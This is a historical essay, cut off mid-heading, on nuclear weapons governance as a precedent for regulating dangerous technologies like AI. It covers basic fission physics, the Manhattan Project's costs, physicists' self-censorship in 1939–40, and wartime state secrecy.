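# Nuclear weapons governance as a model for steering dangerous technology

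## What had to be controlled: uranium, plutonium and the main dates

Nuclear weapons governance is the mix of secrecy rules, laws, trade restrictions, treaties and inspections that governments have used to try to limit who builds nuclear weapons and how many they keep. It began before any government took an interest, when a few physicists in the 1930s tried to keep their own results out of print. Its best-known instrument today is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). People who worry about newer technologies, such as artificial intelligence, often look to nuclear weapons for precedents. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote a history of the bomb for that purpose, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), and warned readers to treat it as a traveller's account of a neighbouring country, not as a map. His history is the main source for the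 costs and comparisons below.

The physics comes first, because it settled which ingredients of a bomb were rare and which were within anyone's reach.

### Fission, the chain reaction and critical mass

In December 1938, the chemist Otto Hahn discovered in Berlin that a neutron striking a uranium nucleus could split it in two. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory of this process, called fission. The fragments together weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass turns into energy. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a survey of the first reactors, puts the energy of one fission at millions of times that of any known chemical reaction.

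A splitting nucleus also releases two or three new neutrons. If these split further nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn, the result is a chain reaction. Its growth depends on k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After n generations, one fission leads to an average of kⁿ fissions. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. If k is exactly 1, the reaction is "critical" and runs at a steady rate, as in a working power reactor. If k is above 1, it is "supercritical" and grows exponentially.

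The growth is very fast. The historian Alex Wellerstein gives 50 to 80 generations for a weapon in the kiloton range (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT), with each fission taking on the order of a nanosecond. If k were 2, eighty doublings would add up to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ fissions, close to the number of atoms in a kilogram of plutonium. About a kilogram fissioned in the Nagasaki bomb, according to Wellerstein's *Critical mass* (2015).

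Many neutrons escape through the surface of the material before they hit anything. A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of them. The critical mass is the amount at which the reaction just sustains itself. For a bare metal sphere at normal density, the National Academy of Sciences' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) gives 48 kg for uranium-235 and 10 kg for plutonium-239. A bomb can work with much less. A shell that reflects neutrons back inward cuts the critical mass roughly in half. Compression helps even more, because critical mass falls with the square of density, so doubling the density cuts it to a quarter. The Nagasaki bomb held 6.2 kg of plutonium, which was safe to handle at normal density. High explosives then squeezed it to more than twice that density.

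### Why natural uranium does not explode

Uranium from the ground is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the element that differ only in weight. About 99.3 percent is uranium-238 and 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the only one of the two that splits readily. The reactor text *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004) explains that uranium-238 mostly slows neutrons down and then absorbs them, so natural uranium on its own can never sustain a chain reaction, no matter how much there is.

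Reactor builders got around this by slowing the neutrons, which leave a fission at about 20 million metres per second. Reed notes that at a couple of thousand metres per second, the chance that a uranium-235 nucleus will fission is more than 200 times the chance that a uranium-238 nucleus will capture the neutron. Uranium-238 nuclei outnumber uranium-235 nuclei by only about 140 to one in natural uranium, so fission is more likely than capture overall. The substance that slows the neutrons is called a moderator. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons to work with natural uranium, but graphite works, and so does heavy water, in which a heavier isotope replaces ordinary hydrogen.

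Slowing neutrons with a moderator does not work in a bomb. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) points out that the neutrons take too long to slow down and the moderator would weigh too much. The heat would also push the uranium apart before much of it had split. For the same reason, a reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb, because it would melt first. A bomb has to use fast neutrons, so it needs fissile material, meaning material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The main fissile materials are plutonium and uranium with most of its uranium-238 removed.

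In May 1939 Francis Perrin, in Paris, published an estimate of 44 tons for the critical mass, far too heavy to drop from an aeroplane. Early in 1940 Frisch, by then in Birmingham, and his colleague Rudolf Peierls asked what would happen with fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235. Britain classed both men as enemy aliens and let them work on fission because radar seemed the more sensitive subject. They calculated a critical mass of 0.6 kg. In *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, the Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021) puts the correct figure at 46 kg and shows that their estimate was almost eighty times too small because they had assumed a likelihood of fission about eight times the true one. The mistake did little harm to their argument, because a wartime government could still consider building a bomb that needed only kilograms of material.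 Britain set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to do so.

### Two routes to a bomb

One route to a bomb is enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235 above the natural 0.7 percent. This is hard because uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by only a little over 1 percent. American engineers used three methods at once to exploit that difference: they pumped uranium gas through porous barriers (gaseous diffusion), bent beams of charged uranium atoms with magnets (the electromagnetic method), and set up strong temperature differences in a uranium fluid (thermal diffusion). Late in the war they realised that each method worked best over a different range of enrichment, so they fed the output of one plant into the next. Once the material exists, the bomb is simple. An explosive charge fires one piece of enriched uranium down a barrel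 into another, and the two together are supercritical.

Wartime teams in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union failed to make the centrifuge, which separates isotopes by spinning them, work for enrichment. Small groups succeeded after the war using existing engineering techniques, and Ord estimates that the centrifuge is about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. As a result, enrichment no longer requires the colossal plants of the 1940s, and controls can no longer depend on plants being too big to hide or too expensive for most countries.

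The other route makes plutonium from uranium-238, the isotope that is otherwise useless for a bomb. When uranium-238 in a reactor captures a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which soon decays into neptunium and then into plutonium-239. Plutonium fissions much as uranium-235 does, and because it is a different element, chemists can extract it from the spent fuel without any enrichment. But reactor plutonium always contains some plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, these would start the chain reaction while the two pieces were still coming together, and the bomb would blow itself apart in a weak explosion. Plutonium therefore needs implosion, in which shaped explosive charges crush a ball of the metal from all sides in a fraction of a millisecond. Ord doubts that the Americans would have managed this in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

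The table sets out, from Ord's account, where each route was difficult in the 1940s.

| | Uranium-235 | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | About 10 tonnes per bomb | About 500 tonnes for a programme that made several bombs |
| Other scarce material | None on the same scale | About 2,000 tonnes of exceptionally pure graphite, or else heavy water, which very few plants produced |
| Large plants | Isotope separation, on a scale beyond any earlier industrial project | Reactors, and chemical works so radioactive that staff ran them by remote control and closed-circuit television |
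| Insights that some teams missed | Only fast neutrons will produce an explosion | Uranium must sit in separate lumps within the moderator; graphite works if it is pure enough |
| Bomb design | Gun, comparatively easy | Implosion, exceptionally difficult |

### What the American programme cost

The United States followed both routes and finished them within days of each other. A working bomb came 6.5 years after the discovery of fission. Ord divides this period into half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment that cost only $15 million, and three years of full effort from September 1942. The total cost was $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 money. Employment peaked in June 1944 at just over 125,000 people. Because many left quickly, around half a million people worked on the project in total.

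Very little of this money paid for science. The enrichment complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 60 percent, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, took another 20 percent. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4 percent, and research and development elsewhere for 4 percent more. About two thirds of all spending went on construction. The scientists on the MAUD committee understood the physics very well but did not foresee this expense. In 1941 they estimated that a plant making ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, and the American plants ended up costing more than forty times as much.

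The material therefore cost far more than the knowledge, but Ord cautions against treating the 8 percent spent on knowledge as a measure of its difficulty. Between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists took part, and no country could have produced many more first-rate ones before the war ended, whatever it paid. America had a large supply partly because Hitler had driven so many Jewish scientists out of Europe. The project was also a small expense relative to the American economy. At its height it absorbed about 0.4 percent of national output, and its total cost equalled nine days of the country's war spending.

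### How far the other programmes got

All five major powers that tried to build a bomb during the war began with much the same physics. Britain led on theory. The MAUD report of July 1941 concluded that a uranium bomb was practicable and did much to speed up the American effort, which British scientists then joined. Britain did not have its own bomb until 1952.

Germany started early, in April 1939, with two rival groups. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, which left the Germans dependent on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that Germany could not build a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale, and Speer paid for little beyond reactor research. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium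 Project 1939* (2016), Heisenberg had thought both routes feasible in principle but too slow for Germany and probably for its enemies as well. His last reactor, 664 uranium cubes hanging in heavy water in a cave at Haigerloch, never went critical. Ord writes that the Germans tried separate lumps of uranium only in February 1945, but Reed's more detailed inventory shows that Kurt Diebner's group got good results with cubes well before that, while Heisenberg persisted with flat plates.

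The Soviet programme shrank after the German invasion of 1941 and had about 20 scientists in 1943. They had only a couple of tonnes of uranium, and they believed a reactor would need enriched uranium until they learned otherwise through espionage. Their first reactor, which Reed describes as a copy of an American design obtained by spies, started up on Christmas Day 1946. Japan's army authorised research in April 1941, and its physicists soon decided that a bomb was theoretically possible but technically out of reach, as the Nuclear Museum recounts. In early 1945 they were still trying to separate isotopes in a leaky chamber, according to The Japan Times (2003).

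### What a government can try to control

Six things in this history offer a government something to take hold of: knowledge, people, materials, plants, tests and finished weapons.

Knowledge is the hardest part of a weapons program to control. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of hearing about fission, and between 1940 and 1941 American, German and British physicists separately worked out that plutonium, which had not yet been discovered, would make an explosive. Less obvious points, such as the need for fast neutrons or the quality of graphite, stayed unknown to some teams for years. Few people could supply such insights, so a state could recruit, vet or isolate them. Materials are heavy, and officials can weigh them, guard them or buy them up, as the United States and Britain tried to do with the world's uranium.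 Plants take years to build, which gives others time to notice. Anyone with the right instruments can detect a test, and other states can count finished weapons, or at least the missiles and aircraft that carry them.

### Main dates, 1938 to 2026

- December 1938: Otto Hahn discovers fission in Berlin.
- March and April 1939: Joliot-Curie's team in Paris publishes evidence that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction.
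- 2 December 1942: Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction.
- July and August 1945: The United States tests a plutonium bomb in New Mexico, then bombs Hiroshima (6 August) and Nagasaki (9 August).
- 1946: The United States proposes an international Atomic Development Authority to own uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities.
- 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first fission bomb.
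- 1952: The United States explodes the first hydrogen bomb, which adds the fusion of light nuclei to fission.
- 1957: The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) comes into being.
- 1964: China becomes the fifth country to test a nuclear weapon, after Britain in 1952 and France in 1960.
- 1968: The NPT opens for signature.
- 5 February 2026: The New START treaty expires, by the date in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The United States and Russia have no bilateral limit on strategic offensive arms for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) note in *(Just Like) New START is Over*.
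- 19 November 2026: The American, Chinese and Russian leaders declare in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought, and announce no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

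## Physicists censor themselves, 1933 to 1940

Leo Szilard was the first person to try to keep nuclear physics secret. He was a Hungarian physicist who fled Germany for England in the spring of 1933, after Hitler came to power. That September, while crossing a London street, he thought of a neutron chain reaction and saw that it might make an atomic bomb, according to *Leo Szilard*, an official biography from the US Department of Energy. Nobody had yet discovered fission, and Szilard did not know which element could sustain such a reaction, though he suspected beryllium.

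### A secret patent and a proposed conspiracy

In 1934 Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. Patents normally make inventions public, but a British law of 1907 let the inventor of a weapon assign the patent to the Crown and have it kept secret. Szilard warned officials of explosives many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs, according to the historian Spencer Weart. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs the whole episode from the physicists' letters and later interviews.

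Historians disagree about why Szilard patented the idea. Weart thinks he was trying to control what others did with it. Alex Wellerstein told the researcher Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans, but wanted British military and technical officials to study the idea closely and then pay for research. They did not, which was somewhat reasonable because the patent relied on a nuclear reaction that no one had observed, and many of its details were wrong. Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary". By December 1938 Szilard had given up and written to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Five weeks later, after hearing about fission, he cancelled the withdrawal.

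His second plan lasted longer. In 1935 he told a British professor that the scientists in the field would need something like a conspiracy. In a letter to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, he proposed that physicists share dangerous experimental results only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He also predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late.

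Leading British physicists gave him a cool reception. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for money. Secrecy itself offended them too. Even the scientists who worried most about the uses of their work believed that science would go wrong, as well as slow down, without open criticism.

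### The pact of spring 1939

News of fission reached Szilard in the United States in January 1939. He wanted to warn the two people most likely to think of a chain reaction, Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, but a bad cold delayed him, and both men thought of it independently. When Fermi received Szilard's request for secrecy, he answered "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent and called that remote. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 percent is not remote if one may die of it. Szilard later told an interviewer that both he and Fermi had wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. The two rarely disagreed about science, according to Szilard's account in Byers (2002), *Fermi and Szilard*, but they disagreed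 from the start about how to act as war approached.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that a cable might follow in some weeks, proposing that nobody publish on the neutrons released in fission. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris. He said he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

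By then two teams at Columbia had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission, just enough to make a chain reaction look possible. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, spent a long meeting urging Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the journal to wait.

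Then they learned of the French note. Fermi said there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard replied that the French had not yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which was the number that mattered. The two left the decision to George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia. While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's circle tried to organize the pact.

On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, signed a long telegram to his friend Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot-Curie. Under the scheme it set out, physicists would go on sending their papers to journals, so that the date of receipt proved who had been first. The journals would hold the papers back until it was certain that printing them would do no harm. Meanwhile the manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Some months later Szilard added that younger physicists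 who had not yet made a name should receive extra salary from a special fund, because they gave up more by keeping silent than established ones did.

Support came quickly. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to back the plan and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, who was visiting America from Copenhagen, doubted that fission could make a devastating explosion and doubted even more that anyone could hide it from military experts, but he went along. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also agreed, as did John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, which handled nearly every important American physics paper. The French were the only group whose support the organisers still needed.

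### The French refusal

Joliot-Curie's team answered around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had heard that an American news agency, Science Service, had already reported the Carnegie group's discovery of neutrons from uranium. The team had misunderstood the discovery. The Carnegie neutrons came from the radioactive fragments some seconds after fission and could not sustain a chain reaction. A later Science Service release had added to the confusion by describing the French result as a confirmation of the Carnegie one. Szilard cabled back that the Carnegie work was harmless and that the group had promised to keep quiet in future. Joliot-Curie replied: "Question studied my opinion is to publish now."

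Weart gathered the team's reasons from their later recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. The team, like Bohr and Fermi, expected no bomb for many years, because everyone then assumed a bomb would require tons of natural uranium. They did expect reactors to produce industrial power, and they feared they would struggle to raise money for this work if others published first. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented promise that, as far as they knew, only two Central European refugees supported. Even if every laboratory kept it, they thought copies passed around four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

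On 7 April they sent *Nature* their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5. Pegram did not know how many people Szilard had won over, and he believed that the Columbia results had already leaked to the University of Illinois. In fact a physicist there, Maurice Goldhaber, knew of them only because Szilard had told him in confidence. Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia's papers went to press.

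The French estimate appeared on 22 April, and governments took notice within days. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace the sequence in Germany. On 24 April the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office about a possible explosive. The Göttingen physicist Georg Joos wrote to the Ministry of Education, and his letter led to an official conference on 29 April, where participants decided to obtain all the uranium in the country. By the summer the German army had its own office for fission research. In Britain the physicist George Thomson alerted his government, and by 26 April a minister was asking colleagues to secure Belgian uranium. Soviet physicists approached the Academy of Sciences, though Weart is less sure that the French paper prompted them.

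### Why one refusal was enough

A single published measurement would reach physicists everywhere, so the pact could achieve little unless everyone kept it. If seven laboratories had each been 90 percent likely to stay silent, independently of one another, the chance of all seven doing so would have been 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. Each new member meant that such a pact covered more of the research, but it also raised the chance that someone would publish.

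A laboratory that kept quiet while others published would lose the credit and protect nothing, so silence made sense only for a group that trusted the rest. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Everyone may prefer that all keep silent, yet each publishes for fear that someone else will. The French had little reason for such trust. They learned from Fermi's letter that they had a competitor, the letter gave no hint that he would hold back, and press reports suggested that the Americans were already talking. Weart thinks the same proposal might have seemed more plausible coming from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American.

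Yet better reassurance might still have failed. If the French were right that a bomb was remote, and if they needed publications to raise money for reactors, then publishing was their best choice whatever anyone else did. The dated manuscripts protected a scientist's claim to a discovery, but they didn't help a laboratory that had to impress its funders that year. Szilard argued that if Columbia kept withholding its results, Joliot-Curie would have to withhold his too, because Columbia would see French results while he saw none of Columbia's. That penalty would have been serious for a laboratory that was behind, but the French were level with Columbia.

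Weart writes that the effort came "within an inch of success". The pact could have hidden the number of neutrons released per fission, but probably only for months. Only two groups had tried to measure it by March, but others had the equipment. The possibility of a fission explosive was already in print, as Badash and colleagues found in the *Science News Letter* of 11 February.

After the collapse, physicists who were unsure whether to publish had nobody to consult. In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, in Birmingham, hesitated to publish a paper on critical mass because he did not want to draw attention to the subject. He published it once he had convinced himself that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely. The same month Siegfried Flügge, in Berlin, published a review in which he calculated that a large enough mass of uranium would react completely in less than a ten-thousandth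 of a second.

### The second attempt, 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American physicists noticed the German silence but went on publishing. In October, after a letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein, President Roosevelt appointed a uranium committee under Lyman Briggs. Szilard hoped the committee would impose secrecy, but it did almost nothing. At a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists might censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

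Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper calculating how a uranium-graphite reactor could run, and asked the editor to delay publication. He also used the paper as leverage. Einstein let the White House know that it would be published unless the government took an interest. In April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis on neutron absorption in uranium, which was already in proof.

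The next case was Anderson and Fermi's new measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which determined whether graphite could serve as a moderator. The result was encouraging, and Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side, and Fermi gave way.

In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper pointing out that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element that should also be fissionable. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest way to get material for a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, in terms that implied an official policy that did not exist. Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing his paper.

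Two weeks later, a letter in the 15 June issue of the *Physical Review* exposed a gap in this arrangement. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley reported that they had made neptunium, the first step in Turner's process, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. They had not broken any agreement, but they had not connected their work on new elements with fission. The letter drew protests from as far away as Britain.

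Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, argued for censorship at an Academy committee meeting around the beginning of June. Members were sceptical, but they set up a committee on publications and put Breit in charge of its uranium section. He wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. Under his plan, editors would send him any paper on fission before printing it, and his committee would circulate it by mail for comment. Harmless papers would go ahead, while sensitive ones would reach only a limited number of researchers. The committee would eventually publish the sensitive papers with their original dates and a note on their authors' public spirit. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

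Within a few weeks, Breit controlled all American publication on fission. The government was not involved, and the United States would not enter the war for another year and a half. The arrangement lasted, and when Glenn Seaborg's group in California sent the *Physical Review* two letters on the discovery of plutonium, the details stayed out of print until after the war, as Jeremy Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

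Breit had an easier task than Szilard had faced in 1939. The war had already stopped the Europeans from publishing, so an American who held back a paper no longer risked letting Paris publish the discovery first. France was collapsing as Breit wrote his letters, and few of his colleagues still needed persuading that the danger was real. He needed agreement only within one country, where a handful of editors controlled what appeared. He also held a post in the National Academy, while Szilard in 1939 had been a refugee without a job. Breit's most useful change was to have reviewers, rather than authors, decide whether a paper should be held back. Goodwill would not have stopped McMillan and Abelson, who saw nothing to hide, but a reviewer who had read Turner's paper would have seen the significance of theirs at once.

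Even so, the committee could hold back papers but not ideas, and German and British physicists reached Turner's conclusion without his paper.

### Did the graphite secret stop the German reactor?

Columbia's figure for carbon was one of the withheld results. Weart argues that if Columbia had published it, German physicists might not have given up graphite for heavy water, and the war might conceivably have taken a different course.

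The dispute is about how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Physicists express a nucleus's tendency to absorb neutrons as an area, here in millibarns (one millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ cm²), and a good moderator has a low value. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi found 3.0 millibarns for carbon. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, built a sphere of Siemens graphite 110 cm across, lowered it into a tank of water and measured how far slow neutrons travelled through it. Theory had led the two physicists to expect a diffusion length of 61 cm, but they measured 36 cm, which implied 9.2 millibarns for the graphite. They then burned a sample and measured the ash to see how much of the absorption came from impurities. Subtracting that share left 7.5 millibarns for the carbon itself. Another German physicist, Karl-Heinz Höcker, had calculated that a graphite reactor would stop multiplying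 neutrons at 7.8 millibarns. Bothe concluded that even carbon free of all mineral impurities would hardly be suitable as a moderator.

Weart took this as the error that Fermi's number would have corrected. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, found from the German reports that Bothe's colleagues had themselves identified the problem as boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few atoms per million spoil the graphite. Joos had warned the Army Ordnance Office about boron in March 1940, ten months before Bothe's experiment. He had tried and failed to remove it with a strong electric current, and he suggested making carbon from sugar instead.

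Bothe's reasons for discounting boron were sensible at the time. A colleague had tested an electrographite sample and found none, and Bothe assumed that any impurity that survived the furnace would also survive burning and turn up in the ash. But some of the boron escapes as vapour when graphite burns. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, reported boron in Bothe's graphite and suggested that this was why it had been missed. By March 1942 he had narrowed the amount to between six and eight atoms per million. When Park and colleagues simulated carbon with seven atoms of boron per million and a trace of cadmium, its absorption came within 1 percent of Bothe's measurement, once that measurement was corrected with modern data.

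Army Ordnance officials knew about the boron when they reviewed the uranium project in February 1942. They wrote that the true value for carbon was probably lower than Bothe's, but rejected carbon anyway because a purer form was "practically impossible" to produce. They were judging what German industry could make, and the translated passages contain no estimate of cost. Materials were short. Pure graphite is made from petroleum coke, and Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had ended in January 1940. German steelmakers needed the coke made from coal.

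The American figure was also less solid than Weart supposed. Anderson and Fermi had measured ordinary commercial graphite, which also contained boron, and Park and colleagues conclude that the low value came largely from experimental errors. A repeat in 1942 gave 4.9 millibarns. In January 1941, two weeks before Bothe, Fermi burned a graphite sample and was equally puzzled to find less than half the expected absorption in the ash. Szilard guessed that the boron was evaporating, but the physicist at a rival graphite company who had measured it for him told him that this was not worth investigating. The Americans succeeded because, in the winter of 1941–42, they found a small Pennsylvania company using exceptionally pure petroleum coke from a nearby refinery. With that coke, hotter furnaces and the highest wartime priority for production, they got graphite at about 4.1 millibarns by Park and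 colleagues' corrected figures, compared with 7.7 for the Siemens graphite.

Publication would probably have helped the Germans a little. Fermi's 3.0 matched the value Heisenberg had assumed in 1939, so it would have suggested to Bothe that his sample was at fault. He still had hopes for graphite in 1940, and he might have looked for boron sooner. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that his firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite that year. But the Americans ordered 250 tons for their first reactor, and nothing in the German record suggests a source on that scale. Hanle's finding reached the German Army ten months before its decision and did not change it. Bothe apparently never heard of the finding directly. The Army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them, so German secrecy may have done more than American secrecy to keep him uninformed.

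The silence also hindered physicists in friendly countries. British physicists followed the lead of French refugees who had brought their heavy-water work to England, and thought carbon an unlikely choice. Weart notes that Fermi's result could have led them to take a different approach too.

### How much Szilard changed

Grace assessed Szilard's efforts in *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report*, she concluded that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His later efforts were more successful. He caused physicists to withhold many sensitive results and seems to have encouraged others to do the same. She judges that he probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across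 the ways events might have gone. This may have made little difference, because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The graphite reports are consistent with her assessment.

In Wellerstein's view, the campaign mattered most because it left behind the first serious system for physicists to review papers for security before publication. Between 1939 and 1943, control passed gradually from individual scientists to journals and Breit's reviewers, then to civilian officials, and finally to the army. The physicists who started the censorship thought it would be temporary.

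## State secrecy and national law, 1940 to the present

The US government began taking control of secrecy from the physicists in June 1940, when it put its uranium committee under a new body for military research. Gregory Breit's reviewers still decided which papers could appear in journals, but the new body applied army and navy rules inside the laboratories. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* recounts that the body had to classify sensitive papers, clear its employees and share information only with those who needed it.

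Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran wartime research, soon saw that secrecy could control people as well as papers. In February 1942 the navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, a leading fission physicist, because he had signed political petitions. Bush overruled the navy. In an archived letter described in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, he argued that a scientist who might be a risk was better inside the project, under oath and observation, than outside it and free to talk. He thought that if a bomb came to look imminent, it might be wise to bring in "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject.

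On 11 March 1942 President Roosevelt approved the full project in a short note that called for "absolute secrecy". The army took charge later that year under General Leslie Groves. The project's leaders read the phrase as an order to hide even the existence of a secret project.

### Compartments, fences and censors

Groves relied mainly on compartmentalization, giving each worker only the information needed for his or her task. The army applied it to factories as well as laboratories. Engineers divided up the blueprints of the production plants so that nobody who held one could tell what the whole plant was for. Equipment orders barred firms from making and assembling an item in the same place, and plant managers split their raw material orders among several suppliers.

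Bernstein lists the badge colours that showed how much each person at Los Alamos was allowed to know. Guards wore yellow and learned nothing classified. Clerks wore blue and could see names and schedules but no technical information. Technicians and secretaries wore red and might know a great deal about their own job, but nothing beyond it. White badges gave the broadest access. In *Loose Talk*, the historian of science Shapin (2021) reports Wellerstein's guess that 1 percent of the Manhattan Project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were building an atomic weapon. At the peak of employment, that would have been little more than a thousand people.

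Many scientists hated compartmentalization. A June 1943 agreement on exchanges between the Chicago laboratory and Los Alamos named the people who could pass information and barred them from discussing production reactors, weapons or schedules. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that the policy made him work with "three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because nobody had put together the facts showing that uranium-235 could be produced in quantity.

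Szilard's figure cannot be checked, and he was a determined opponent of Groves, but the project's practice gives his complaint some support. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves that progress depended on scientists talking across specialities, and held a regular colloquium at Los Alamos for white-badge holders. The rules were therefore loosest for the people with the hardest problems to solve, who also knew the most valuable secrets.

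Other measures kept the project secret from outsiders. The army put the bomb laboratory on a remote New Mexico mesa because it thought secrets would leak too easily from universities, and censors there read the staff's mail. On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, asked editors not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing or fission, according to the Nuclear Museum. Agents investigated even trivial slips. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The project's official history counted more than 1,500 such leak cases, most of them careless talk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Offenders usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage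 Act. The official history attributed people's silence more to patriotism than to fear of the law.

### Keeping Congress out

The project's leaders also hid it from Congress. Wellerstein notes that Congress could have cut off the programme's money, while Germany probably could not have stopped it even if it had known about it. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to attack the budget and to make public the rumours he had heard, including one that a barrel of the new substance would keep Berlin burning for a year. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, refused to tell him anything, and Engel backed down. Near the end of the project Groves counted seven members of Congress who had officially been told about the bomb.

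Harry Truman had tried to look into the Manhattan Project as a senator and learned nothing more about it as vice president. According to the Department of Energy, Stimson and Groves first briefed him fully on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. Truman would soon have to answer for the bomb as an elected official, but he had taken no part in the decisions that produced it.

### The Quebec Agreement

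Britain had started ahead in theoretical work, but by late 1942 British visitors found the Americans using compartmentalization as a convenient reason to tell them less. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill settled the dispute in August 1943 with the *Quebec Agreement*. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent, and not to pass information to third parties unless both agreed. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain would get after the war.

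Under the terms on information, a joint committee in Washington and its technical advisers would see everything, and scientists working on the same problem in the two countries would exchange results in full. Exchanges about the design, construction and operation of large plants, however, each needed a special arrangement approved by the committee. Britain therefore had only conditional access to information about the plants, which had absorbed about four fifths of the money.

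### What other countries learned

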